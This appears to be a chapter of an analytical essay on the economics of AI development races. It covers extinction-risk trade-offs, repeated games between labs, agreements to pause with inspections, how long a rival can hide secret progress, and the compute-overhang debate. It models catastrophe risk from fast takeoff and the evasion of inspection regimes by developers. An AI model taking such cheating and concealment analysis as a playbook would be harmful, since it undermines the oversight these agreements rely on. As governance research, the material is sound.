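A society with no rivals still has to decide how much danger to accept for faster growth. The economist Charles Jones studied this choice in a 2024 paper in which AI raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, a planner chooses how long to run the AI, and the best length of time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

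A small example shows why. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > extinction risk × v

Suppose growth is 10 percent a year, the extinction risk is 1 percent a year and v starts at 6. The planner stops the AI when v reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, v rises by 0.1 a year, so the AI runs for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33 percent. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the last, v reaches 10 after about four and a half years and the chance of extinction is 4 percent.

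The discount rate does not appear in this condition. Extra consumption and extinction both take effect at once and last forever, so impatience shrinks the gain and the loss equally. If the extra growth took years to reach consumers, an impatient planner would stop sooner. Jones also found that planners should accept much more risk if AI reduces mortality, because richer people place a high value on living longer.

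In Jones's model, stopping is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop this assumption. If existing technology is already dangerous, slower progress means more time at each dangerous level. Suppose that society has ten levels to pass before it is safe and that existing technology carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. Advancing adds hazard too, equal at each level to 0.2 percent times the number of levels passed per year. At g levels a year, the total hazard in percentage points is

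5 / g + 2 × g

Total risk is 11 at half a level a year, 6.3 at 1.6 levels, and 7.7 at three levels. Stopping progress would leave the yearly hazard in place forever. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk.

They also describe an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger rises and then falls as a society gets richer. Wealthier people lose less wellbeing by giving up some consumption, and they have a better future to protect, so they spend more on safety. Patience, meaning a lower discount rate r, strengthens this motive. If humanity's welfare stays constant and the extinction risk is M a year, its future is worth 1 / (r + M) years of present welfare. Permanently cutting M from 1 to 0.5 percent is then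 worth 3.6 years of present welfare if r is 3 percent, but only about four weeks if r is 25 percent.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reads too much into these results when it argues that a pause merely prolongs exposure to existing dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument concerns acceleration that affects all sectors equally, and they make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for acceleration that is itself dangerous. Speeding up AI alone might be such an exception. In their models, faster growth brings safety sooner because wealth and protective technology arrive sooner. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates with time, so going faster leaves less of it at each level of capability. Whatever the discount rate, whether haste is dangerous depends on which assumption fits AI better.

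### When doom itself makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner argue that the risk of extinction works like a discount rate. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of dying in a given year and humanity has a 1 percent chance of extinction. A selfish person discounts next year's consumption by about 3 percent, because either event would prevent them from enjoying it. In a population of constant size, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts by only 1 percent, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

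If people learn that the extinction risk is really 3 percent, the selfish person's discount rate rises from 3 to 5 percent and the altruist's from 1 to 3 percent. If a project costs 1 now and returns 1.3 in 20 years, the return is worth 1.06 today at a 1 percent rate, so the altruist invests. At 3 percent it is worth only 0.71, so the altruist does not. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger people see, the less they want to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, because that belief also lowers the discount rate.

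The exception covers most of what a safety programme is for. By the formula 1 / (r + M), with r at 3 percent, a measure that removes half a percentage point of yearly risk is worth 3.6 years of welfare if the risk is 1 percent but only 0.3 years if it is 10 percent, which agrees with the paradox. But a measure that halves the risk is worth 3.6 years at 1 percent and 4.8 years at 10 percent. More danger can therefore make prevention more valuable when a measure removes a fixed share of it. The paradox is strongest when people think they can remove only a little of a large risk.

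A laboratory has reason to slow down if its own speed creates the danger. But a danger that continues regardless of its speed, such as the risk of a nuclear war, works like a discount rate if superintelligence would end it, so pessimism about the rest of the world can make a race faster. If three laboratories each believed that such a danger amounted to 1 percent a month, their racing hurdle would rise from 8.3 to 11.3 percent.

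### Should future generations count less?

Many philosophers reject discounting for time alone, because it treats people's lives as less important for being born later. On this view, a planner may still discount for the chance that future people will never exist. Growiec and Prettner's altruist discounts for this reason even without any preference for the present.

Counting future generations fully can justify very long delays, as Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. The calculation assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the reduction.

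Waiting is much more dangerous for people who care only about their own survival than for humanity as a whole, because they will die of other causes anyway. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) therefore finds that such people should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. In Bostrom's formulas, if the reward is enormous and the risk of a launch falls by a tenth each year, a humanity that faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk from other causes should wait until the launch risk is below about 1 percent. Under the same conditions, a person with 40 years to live should launch once the risk falls to 19 percent.

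Moral arguments for patience could therefore make a large difference to a planner who sets the pace for everyone, but they would do much less in a competitive race. If all three laboratories in Gan's baseline stopped discounting altogether, their racing hurdle would fall only from 8.3 to 7.5 percent, because each would still want to arrive before the others.

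## Can rivals restrain each other when takeoff is fast?

The laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* keep racing even when they value the future fully, partly because each picks its pace once and cannot react to the others. If rivals can react, each has a selfish reason to hold back, because speeding up may lead the others to do the same. This restrains them only if they expect to deal with each other for long enough and quickly notice when one of them speeds up. A fast takeoff leaves less time for repeated dealings and for noticing that a rival has sped up.

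### Retaliation takes time

Suppose two laboratories choose each month whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 3 that month. If both race, each earns 1. A laboratory that races while its rival holds back earns 5, and the rival earns 0. Whatever its rival does, a laboratory earns more in a single month by racing. Over many months, each can follow the rule "hold back until the other races, then race forever", which game theorists call a grim trigger.

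A laboratory that cheats on such a rival earns 5 a month until the rival reacts and 1 a month after that. Let w be the chance that the game is still going when the rival reacts. On average, cheating then earns 5 × (1 − w) + 1 × w for each month of the game, and holding back earns 3. Holding back is at least as good when

w ≥ 0.5

This weight is the shadow of the future. If the game lasts m months on average, it continues from one month to the next with probability 1 − 1/m, and if the rival needs L months to detect cheating, then

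w = (1 − 1/m)^L

| Average length of the game | Time to detect cheating | Weight w | Total from holding back | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **36 months** | 6 months | 0.84 | 108 | 58 |
| **6 months** | 6 months | 0.33 | 18 | 22 |
| **6 months** | 2 months | 0.69 | 18 | 13 |

Restraint survives a detection delay of up to a little over two years in the three-year game, but only a little under four months in the six-month game. Impatience also lowers the weight, but by less. A leader with a 25 percent chance of losing power over a full year discounts the future by about 2.4 percent a month, which would cut the first weight from 0.84 to 0.73.

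These payoffs stay the same throughout the game, which makes restraint look easier in the short takeoff than it would be. When progress is accelerating, a month of secret racing yields more capability, so the reward for cheating should be higher. If that reward were 9 instead of 5, the weight would have to reach 0.75, and even two-month detection would be too slow in the six-month game.

### Why a known last round is fatal

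In these examples, nobody knows which month will be the last. If both laboratories instead know that the race ends after month 18, both race in that month because nobody can retaliate afterward. Since both will race in month 18 whatever happens, neither is rewarded for holding back in month 17, so both race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so both race from the start.

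Uncertainty about where the self-improvement threshold lies helps rivals restrain each other, because they don't know which round is the last. But they may come to expect less remaining time as they approach the threshold. If it takes six months to detect that a rival has stopped holding back, restraint is no longer worthwhile once they expect less than about nine more months. If detection takes two months, the cutoff is about three and a half months. If both rivals can foresee the date when they will reach the cutoff, that date acts as a last round, and restraint can then break down in each earlier round, starting with the one just before it. More accurate forecasts of the threshold could therefore make cooperation harder.

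### Advancing no faster than safety

In the repeated game, only the rival punishes a cheat. AI developers may also face a disaster that harms everyone, whether or not the rival notices the cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when that danger is enough to make profit-seeking firms slow down without a government, as several heads of AI companies proposed in September 2026.

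Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, stopping was permanent, and slow detection could make endless racing self-enforcing. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk continues even if they pause, until the threshold catches up. A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows.

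In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate r is 3 and safety advances at half the top speed. The hazard rises with distance above the threshold and affects the value of racing as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would. They give no unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit by 20 percent a year, its rival's full-speed progress lowers it by 10 percent a year, the discount rate is 30 percent a year and the effective hazard is 9 percent a year.

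They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at top speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together exactly as fast as the threshold moves. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader usually slows down until they are level.

Two level firms that race increase their profits by 10 percent a year, and two that pace increase them by 5 percent. Measured in years of current profit, each strategy is worth

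pacing: 1 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00

racing: 1 / (0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45

Pacing is better for both as long as the hazard is at least 5 percent, the growth that they give up. In general, this condition is

hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down alone to the pace of safety lowers the firm's growth by 10 percentage points, or (1 − g) × α, because it loses ground to the rival. The firm therefore keeps racing if the hazard is below 10 percent. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

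| Effective hazard in the example | Is joint pacing an equilibrium? | Is joint racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 5% a year** | No | Yes |
| **5% to 10% a year** | Yes | Yes |
| **Above 10% a year** | Yes | No |

At 9 percent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects from the other. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold and one year of full-speed progress ahead. If it slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up in two years. If the follower then slows to that pace too, the leader's position is worth 3.70 years of profit, more than the 3.45 it would get by racing. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its head start for two safe years and its position is worth 3.40, less than it would get by racing.

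Restraint also has to start early enough. If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to stop until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 9 percent, level firms do this only if safety catches up in less than about 15 months. Otherwise, racing is worth more to them than waiting.

### Can better threats extend the range?

The three regions rest on the assumption that firms respond only to the current state of capabilities and safety. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to past behavior, which makes a grim trigger possible: both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races.

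Within that limit, the firms can pace forever if and only if pacing is always worth at least as much to each of them as joint racing. In the example, the hazard still has to be at least 5 percent. No threat can lower this minimum, because a firm that races on its own always gets at least the value of joint racing, since its rival can go no faster than top speed.

Cooperation between firms need not be safe, either, because patient firms might use it to share the profits of a dangerous race. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the discount rate and a constant hazard rate add up to less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races past the safety threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. In the example, the two rates would have to add up to less than 20 percent a year, so the firms would have to be far more patient than the example assumes.

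### How long can a firm hide its progress?

AI companies can see one another's released models but not the ones they keep in-house. Suppose that each firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a lag L, and that profits and danger also begin then. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can respond. This setup leaves out copying, so the rival can't use it to win back the lead.

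With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, the value of cheating for a firm in the example, in years of profit, is

(1 − e^(−0.24 L)) / 0.24 + e^(−0.24 L) / 0.29

The first term is what the firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns once both race. At a lag of 6.1 years, the terms are 3.2 and 0.8, so cheating is worth 4, the same as pacing. At any longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing and the agreement fails.

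If the hazard is below 5 percent, pacing fails even with the shortest lag. Above 10 percent, pacing works with any lag, because racing in secret would not benefit a firm even if its rival never found out. Hidden progress therefore matters only between 5 and 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms in that range could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal models, which would shorten the lag.

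### What a faster takeoff changes

Six years is a long time to hide a model, but the figure belongs to an example in which full-speed progress raises profit by only 20 percent a year. To represent a faster takeoff, let the firms' top speed be v instead of 1 and leave everything else unchanged. This only rescales Fudenberg and Koh's result, and they do not present it as a claim about takeoff. With a constant hazard, racing is worth 1 / (r − v × (α − β) + hazard) and pacing is still worth 1 / (r − g × (α − β)). Pacing is therefore possible only if

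hazard ≥ (v − g) × (α − β)

The faster the firms can go, the more growth they give up by going only as fast as safety work allows, so the danger has to be greater before they will hold back.

| Top speed | Lowest hazard at which firms can pace | Hazard above which joint racing fails | Longest lag that pacing survives at a 9% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5% | 10% | 6.1 years |
| **1.1** | 6% | 12% | 2.6 years |
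| **1.2** | 7% | 14% | 1.3 years |
| **1.4** | 9% | 18% | none |
| **2** | 15% | 30% | pacing is impossible |

Raising the top speed by a fifth shortens the longest tolerable lag by almost four fifths. In an extreme takeoff, where racing made both firms' profits grow 100 percentage points a year faster than pacing would, the hazard rate would have to be 100 percent a year, which is a 63 percent chance of disaster within twelve months.

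Faster safety research helps, but to keep the minimum hazard from rising, it has to gain as much speed as capability research in absolute terms. If the top speed of capability research doubles from 1 to 2 and the speed of safety research also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the minimum hazard still rises from 5 to 10 percent. It stays at 5 percent only if safety research reaches a speed of 1.5.

The conclusion also depends on assuming a constant hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 percentage points for each year of full-speed progress beyond the safety threshold, so faster firms get into danger sooner. If the top speed doubles, the effective hazard rises from 9 to about 21 percent, above the 15 percent needed, so the firms can still pace. A faster takeoff undermines restraint mainly if the hazard does not grow much as firms move further past the safety threshold.

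Neither version includes recursive self-improvement. The top speed is the same at every level of capability, so a secret lead grows only while the rival holds back. If more capable systems also did faster research, a secret lead would keep growing after the rival discovered it. The lags in the table would then probably be too long.

### When danger replaces a long future

The risk of a shared disaster can keep rivals from racing even when the game is too short for retaliation to deter cheating. In the monthly game that lasts six months on average, with cheating detected after six months, cheating earned 22 and holding back earned 18. If each month in which anyone races carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that ends all later payoffs for both, cheating earns only about 17. Above a 13 percent monthly chance, holding back is better even if the rival never retaliates.

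The risk of disaster can also keep restraint from unravelling. Suppose each laboratory has a business worth 30 that will continue after a known last month unless a disaster destroys it. Racing alone in that month gains 2 but adds a 10 percent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 3. Each laboratory then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, so restraint need not collapse in the last month or any earlier one. But if the danger is the same whether one or both race, holding back when the rival races doesn't reduce the danger and lowers the laboratory's payoff by 1. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

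When the hazard is constant, the firms' patience does not affect these cutoffs, just as patience did not affect Jones's choice between growth and extinction. If the hazard rises as the firms outpace safety, much of the danger comes after the early gains. Impatient firms then give that danger less weight, which makes pacing harder.

The firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it. In the example, a firm that thinks the hazard is 3 percent will not pace, even if it is really 9 percent. Firms also count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

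### Why agreements have a clock

Gan studies restraint between two countries that have more at stake than profit and can pay for inspections. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader and a follower six months behind agree, at the start of a takeoff, to stop capability research for 36 months and continue safety research. The danger is smaller if they comply, but either could secretly restart capability research. Gan finds that the agreement weakens with time, even though the capability gap stays the same.

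Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. Suppose the follower has as much compute as the leader, copies nothing, and needs 4.4 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats on the first day. In Gan's calibration, compute quadruples every year, which doubles the pace of research. The same secret programme would therefore need only 2.4 months if it started after a year of compliance, and 1.2 months after two years. The time left for the other side to discover cheating and respond, which Gan calls the response window, shrinks accordingly.

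In Gan's main case, the weaker follower, which mostly copies, would need 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years.

In the game, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and control of the outcome at 4, which rivals split equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 and developing lowers it by 0.8. If both comply, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

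If inspectors catch a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because the cheat's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it gets by complying. More frequent inspections reach that chance sooner but lower the payoff from complying. In the example, each percentage point of monthly detection rate lowers a country's payoff by 0.27, and the country will give up no more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The highest rate it will accept is therefore 5.6 percent a month, which takes 6.9 months to produce a 32 percent chance of detection.

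| Months into the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 4.5% | 1.30 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 | Barely |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 | No |

The countries can sustain the agreement until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting has the same effect. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country will agree to it.

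Doubling the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the end date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. But Gan adjusts the longer takeoff so that the follower still starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, so the test doesn't show how takeoff speed affects the follower's position, which is where a faster takeoff might hurt most.

Agreements are harder between closer rivals. With equal compute and a six-month lag, the initial window of 4.4 months is too short, though halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement possible. If the two countries are also level in capability, the outcome depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. An agreement lasts until month 12.4 if 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, but none can start if six months is enough. A nearly winner-take-all payoff therefore makes rivals race harder and leaves them less time to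 respond to cheating.

The countries can also lengthen the agreement by committing to the same safety research and verifying it, which makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

In this model, deterrence can hold even though a cheat would have a 68 percent chance of success, a risk few governments would accept from a rival. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of 19 percent a month, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. Gan also treats each review date separately. If both governments know that the agreement will fail at month 18.9, complying at month 18 is worth less than the value in the table, and cooperation could unravel backwards from the end, as in the game with a known last round.

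Gan may overstate what a cheat would gain. If the follower secretly advances from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the follower then has nobody left to copy and does its own research much more slowly, so the leader restarts and still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. The secret advance is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then.

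The payoffs also assume less danger than the takeoff scenario they accompany. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a leader that discovers cheating at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The threat to retaliate becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger always favours pacing because it makes racing less attractive to the firm that would cheat, but in Gan's model it also makes retaliation less attractive to the country that would have to punish cheating.

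## Does racing now lead to a slower and safer takeoff?

In Gan's agreement between two countries, chips pile up while both sides hold back, so development is faster if it later restarts. Researchers call unused compute, or any other unused input that would allow a sudden jump, an overhang. Some developers have concluded that they can avoid an overhang by not waiting. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the best-known version of this argument, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), in February 2023. He wrote that many at the company considered the safest combination to be "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", where a timeline is the time left until human-level AI. He argued that starting early would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave "less of a compute overhang", and that the resulting slower takeoff would give people more time to solve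 the safety problem by experience.

The hardware part of the argument rests on the assumption that the supply of chips grows whether or not anyone trains large models on them. Developers who hold back can therefore start again with a training run many times larger than their last one. If they instead use every chip as it arrives, their models can improve only as fast as factories deliver chips, and people get to know each level of capability before the next.

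Suppose an AI needs 100 units of compute to match human researchers and 10,000 units to far surpass them. The available compute is 1 unit today and doubles every six months.

| Developers start | Compute available then | Human-level AI arrives | Superhuman AI arrives | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 1 | Month 40 | Month 80 | 40 months |
| **In four years** | 256 | Month 48 | Month 80 | 32 months |
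| **In six years** | 4,096 | Month 72 | Month 80 | 8 months |

The late start removes most of the time people would have had to study human-level systems, without postponing superhuman AI. The result depends on chips arriving at the same rate in every row and on latecomers already having the methods to use them.

### The fuller case from 2023

Supporters of OpenAI's strategy conceded that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer than a slow takeoff soon, but they argued that takeoff was more likely to be slow if it started soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies worked at the frontier, all of them Western, and most of them acknowledged the danger. Large training runs needed so much compute that everyone could see who was doing them. Later, rivals might be more numerous and less cautious, and there might be more chips to exploit.

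They also argued that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and developers could use each generation of models to help align the next. Governments tend to regulate only after they see a problem, and the public adapts to AI by using it. The leading company might therefore be right to use up an overhang deliberately, even though this would bring human-level AI closer.

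One objection is that a company cannot choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology. A defender of racing now answered with invented odds. If takeoff will be fast whatever companies do, racing cuts the chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. If overhangs largely determine the speed, racing raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. With these odds, racing is the better bet if there is more than about a 2 percent chance that overhangs largely determine the speed. That threshold is low mainly because the example assumes such a large gain in survival. If racing raised the chance of survival only from 5 to 6 percent, it would be the better bet only if overhangs were more likely than not to largely determine the speed.

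### Chips, algorithms and products

The table describes a hardware overhang. Undiscovered algorithms can create an overhang too, because better algorithms get more work out of the same chips. Suppose the best possible algorithms are 100 times as efficient as today's, and a human-level AI would find whatever people had missed almost immediately. If people find nothing beforehand, human-level AI arrives in month 40 and becomes superhuman in the same month. If people find a tenfold improvement first, human-level AI arrives in month 20. The AI then finds the remaining tenfold improvement, but there aren't enough chips for superhuman AI until month 40. The early research adds 20 months with human-level systems without making superhuman AI arrive any sooner.

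This is the strongest form of the argument, but it depends on the stock of discoveries being fixed. If a human-level AI could always find another hundredfold improvement, however much people had already found, the early research would bring both dates forward to month 20 without making takeoff slower or safer.

Jones's growth equation lies between these extremes. For a given amount of AI labour, starting with algorithms that are ten times better divides the pace of progress by 10^b, where b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The pace falls by 82 percent if b is 0.75 and by 44 percent if b is 0.25. Early research therefore slows a takeoff least when ideas stay easy to find, which is also when self-sustaining acceleration is most likely.

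A third kind of overhang consists of products that AI could already support but nobody has released or adopted. Altman argued that regular releases let people, institutions and the economy adjust gradually. If a company kept its models to itself for years, the public would face a sudden change when it, or a rival with similar models, released them. This argument supports releasing existing systems but not building the next one faster, as Scott Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He wrote that a company aiming for gradual adjustment would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

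### Racing also builds chips

Developers can use up a hardware overhang only if their own demand doesn't enlarge it. In the earlier example, suppose the supply of chips doubles once a year while nobody is racing and every six months once development starts. After six years of waiting, developers have 64 units instead of 4,096. Human-level AI arrives in month 76 and superhuman AI in month 116. The time between them is still 40 months, and both arrive three years later than they would have without the wait.

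In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely discussed a report that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely didn't expect him to succeed but noted that even 1 percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would shorten timelines and speed up the takeoff, the opposite of what Altman had recommended a year earlier. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Altman told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write about why it would fail.

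A company can move chips from one use to another within days, so chips in constant use can still be an overhang, though OpenAI could argue that they are not. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research and 45 percent for customers. If it moved all of its customers' compute to research, it would have 1.9 times as much research compute and progress 38 percent faster. The commercial race therefore builds a reserve of compute that any laboratory could move to research late in a takeoff.

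### The backfire model

The LessWrong forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes the room for growth that racing uses up from the room that remains. It models capability as the sum of three quantities, each counted in factors of ten: spending on training, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the capability that software gets from that computing power. Each has a limit, and its overhang is how much it can still grow before reaching that limit. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed threshold.

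Because the threshold is fixed, using up more of one quantity before takeoff leaves more of the others. Suppose the three must contribute ten factors of ten between them. If spending contributes four instead of two, hardware and software need to contribute only six instead of eight. The AIs that then take over the research have two more factors of ten of hardware and software progress left to make. In the model, this matters most for software, which has the largest overhang and which AI can improve fastest.

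Higher spending also allows more copies of a model to run, because the larger computer used to train it can run them afterwards. The post assumes that 100 times the spending allows ten times as many copies, which improve software about three times as fast.

The post compares a baseline with a scenario in which developers use up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff. The peak speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year if the extra copies don't count, and from 24 to 52 if they do. These speeds are absurd as forecasts, and the post calls them "much more illustrative than predictive". Several of the input values are arbitrary, including the assumption that, before adjusting for delays, each overhang shrinks 100 times faster once takeoff starts.

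The result also disappears if timelines are long, because developers would then reach the spending limit before takeoff anyway, and spending earlier would not change the starting point. A commenter objected that the spending overhang doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so increasing spending quickly gives the overhang less time to grow. The model leaves out this effect, which favours racing.

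The model supports part of Altman's case and contradicts another part. Research on software efficiency lowers the peak speed of takeoff, so a pause that stopped only this research would raise it. More spending on training also raises the peak speed. Companies do both at once, and Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year, so it's unclear which effect is larger. The post also doesn't account for the years of safety research that would be lost if takeoff came earlier.

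### How much is early time worth?

Alexander calls this loss of time "burning timeline". In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus predicted superintelligence around 2043, and a year later around 2031, though Alexander considered the change something of an overreaction. The new forecast left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Suppose racing brought superintelligence 12 years closer but made the takeoff two years longer. The period before takeoff would be 14 years shorter, so racing would be worthwhile only if a year of work during takeoff were worth more than seven earlier years. In the example with a fixed stock of algorithms, racing doesn't bring superhuman AI any closer, so it is worthwhile if takeoff time is worth any more than earlier time.

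Altman valued takeoff time highly because, in his experience, OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Altman had asked to comment on a draft, disagreed. He thought that if companies stopped improving AI immediately, safety researchers would have many years of catching up to do, for example in understanding how existing models work. He also doubted that releasing a series of weak systems would smooth out the sharp change he expected, or spare developers from problems they must solve at the first attempt. He suspected the argument was a rationalisation for work the company enjoyed. Altman changed some wording after the comments but kept the claim that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one.

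The researchers Alexander consulted told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. This suggests that stronger models help safety research less once researchers have enough to study. But a few conversations from 2023 are weak evidence, and they don't show whether researchers can learn to control much stronger models by studying today's.

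The extra time also helps only if safety researchers get the resources to use it. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work backed his account to Fortune (2024).

Alexander also doubted, more basically, whether racing gains any time at all. OpenAI's competitors had comparable language models within months, so its speed had moved everyone forward together. But he took seriously the hope that a frightening but limited accident would lead governments and companies to cooperate. If racing lengthened the interval between such an accident and superintelligence from five months to five years, they might respond in time. That again depends on whether early racing lengthens the takeoff.

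### A pause while compute keeps growing

A laboratory that pauses while its compute keeps growing creates the overhang that Altman feared. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates the effect of a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of takeoff. The baseline scenario is an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. To isolate the effect of the overhang, Gan assumes that safety research during the pause achieves nothing.

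When the laboratory restarts, it has four times as much compute, so its research goes twice as fast as before the pause. This advantage shrinks to about 35 percent by the end of takeoff, because a year's delay matters less the more compute has grown. The laboratory needs about 11 months for the rest of the takeoff instead of 18, so it finishes only about five months late.

The year-long pause adds 0.028 to the total danger, because the model that the laboratory holds carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month. It also removes 0.201, because the laboratory spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels after the restart. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. The overhang makes the pause safer here because half of the danger is state hazard, which has less time to accrue when progress is faster.

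The other half is step hazard, which Gan assumes depends on how far the frontier advances and not on how fast, so catching up quickly adds no hazard. Altman's worry implies instead that each step may be more dangerous if people have only a week to test each new system rather than a month.

Suppose doubling the speed also doubles the step hazard of every advance, while the total danger at full speed stays the same as before. Under Gan's formulas, the catch-up then adds about 0.29 of hazard, more than the 0.201 it saves, and the same pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to nearly 78 percent. The pause breaks even if doubling the speed raises step hazard by roughly 55 percent. Nobody has measured how step hazard changes with speed, so Gan's result cannot settle whether overhangs are harmful.

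The start date of a pause also matters. If research achieves nothing, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk even when the danger of a step doesn't depend on speed. By then the existing model is dangerous enough that a year-long pause adds more risk than the faster finish removes.

If safety research works as well as Gan assumes in the calibration, the benefit of learning is much larger than any effect of the overhang. A 12-month pause starting six weeks into takeoff, with research compute moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 20 percent, even though the laboratory resumes at full speed afterwards.

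A regulator could also stop a laboratory from using the overhang all at once by limiting the share of its compute that goes to research. After a year's pause, the laboratory would need only an eighth of its compute to keep its original pace. A regulator strong enough to enforce a pause might be able to enforce such a limit. If an international agreement collapsed, however, nobody would be left to enforce the limit, and the AI Futures Project warns that the unused compute could then lead to a very fast takeoff.

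### Has a pause ever ended in a jump?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for technologies in which the use of a crucial input, like chips for AI, fell behind and then caught up suddenly. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, its author concluded that overhangs are uncommon. Land speed records partly fit the pattern, but the catch-up didn't last, and few people worked on them.

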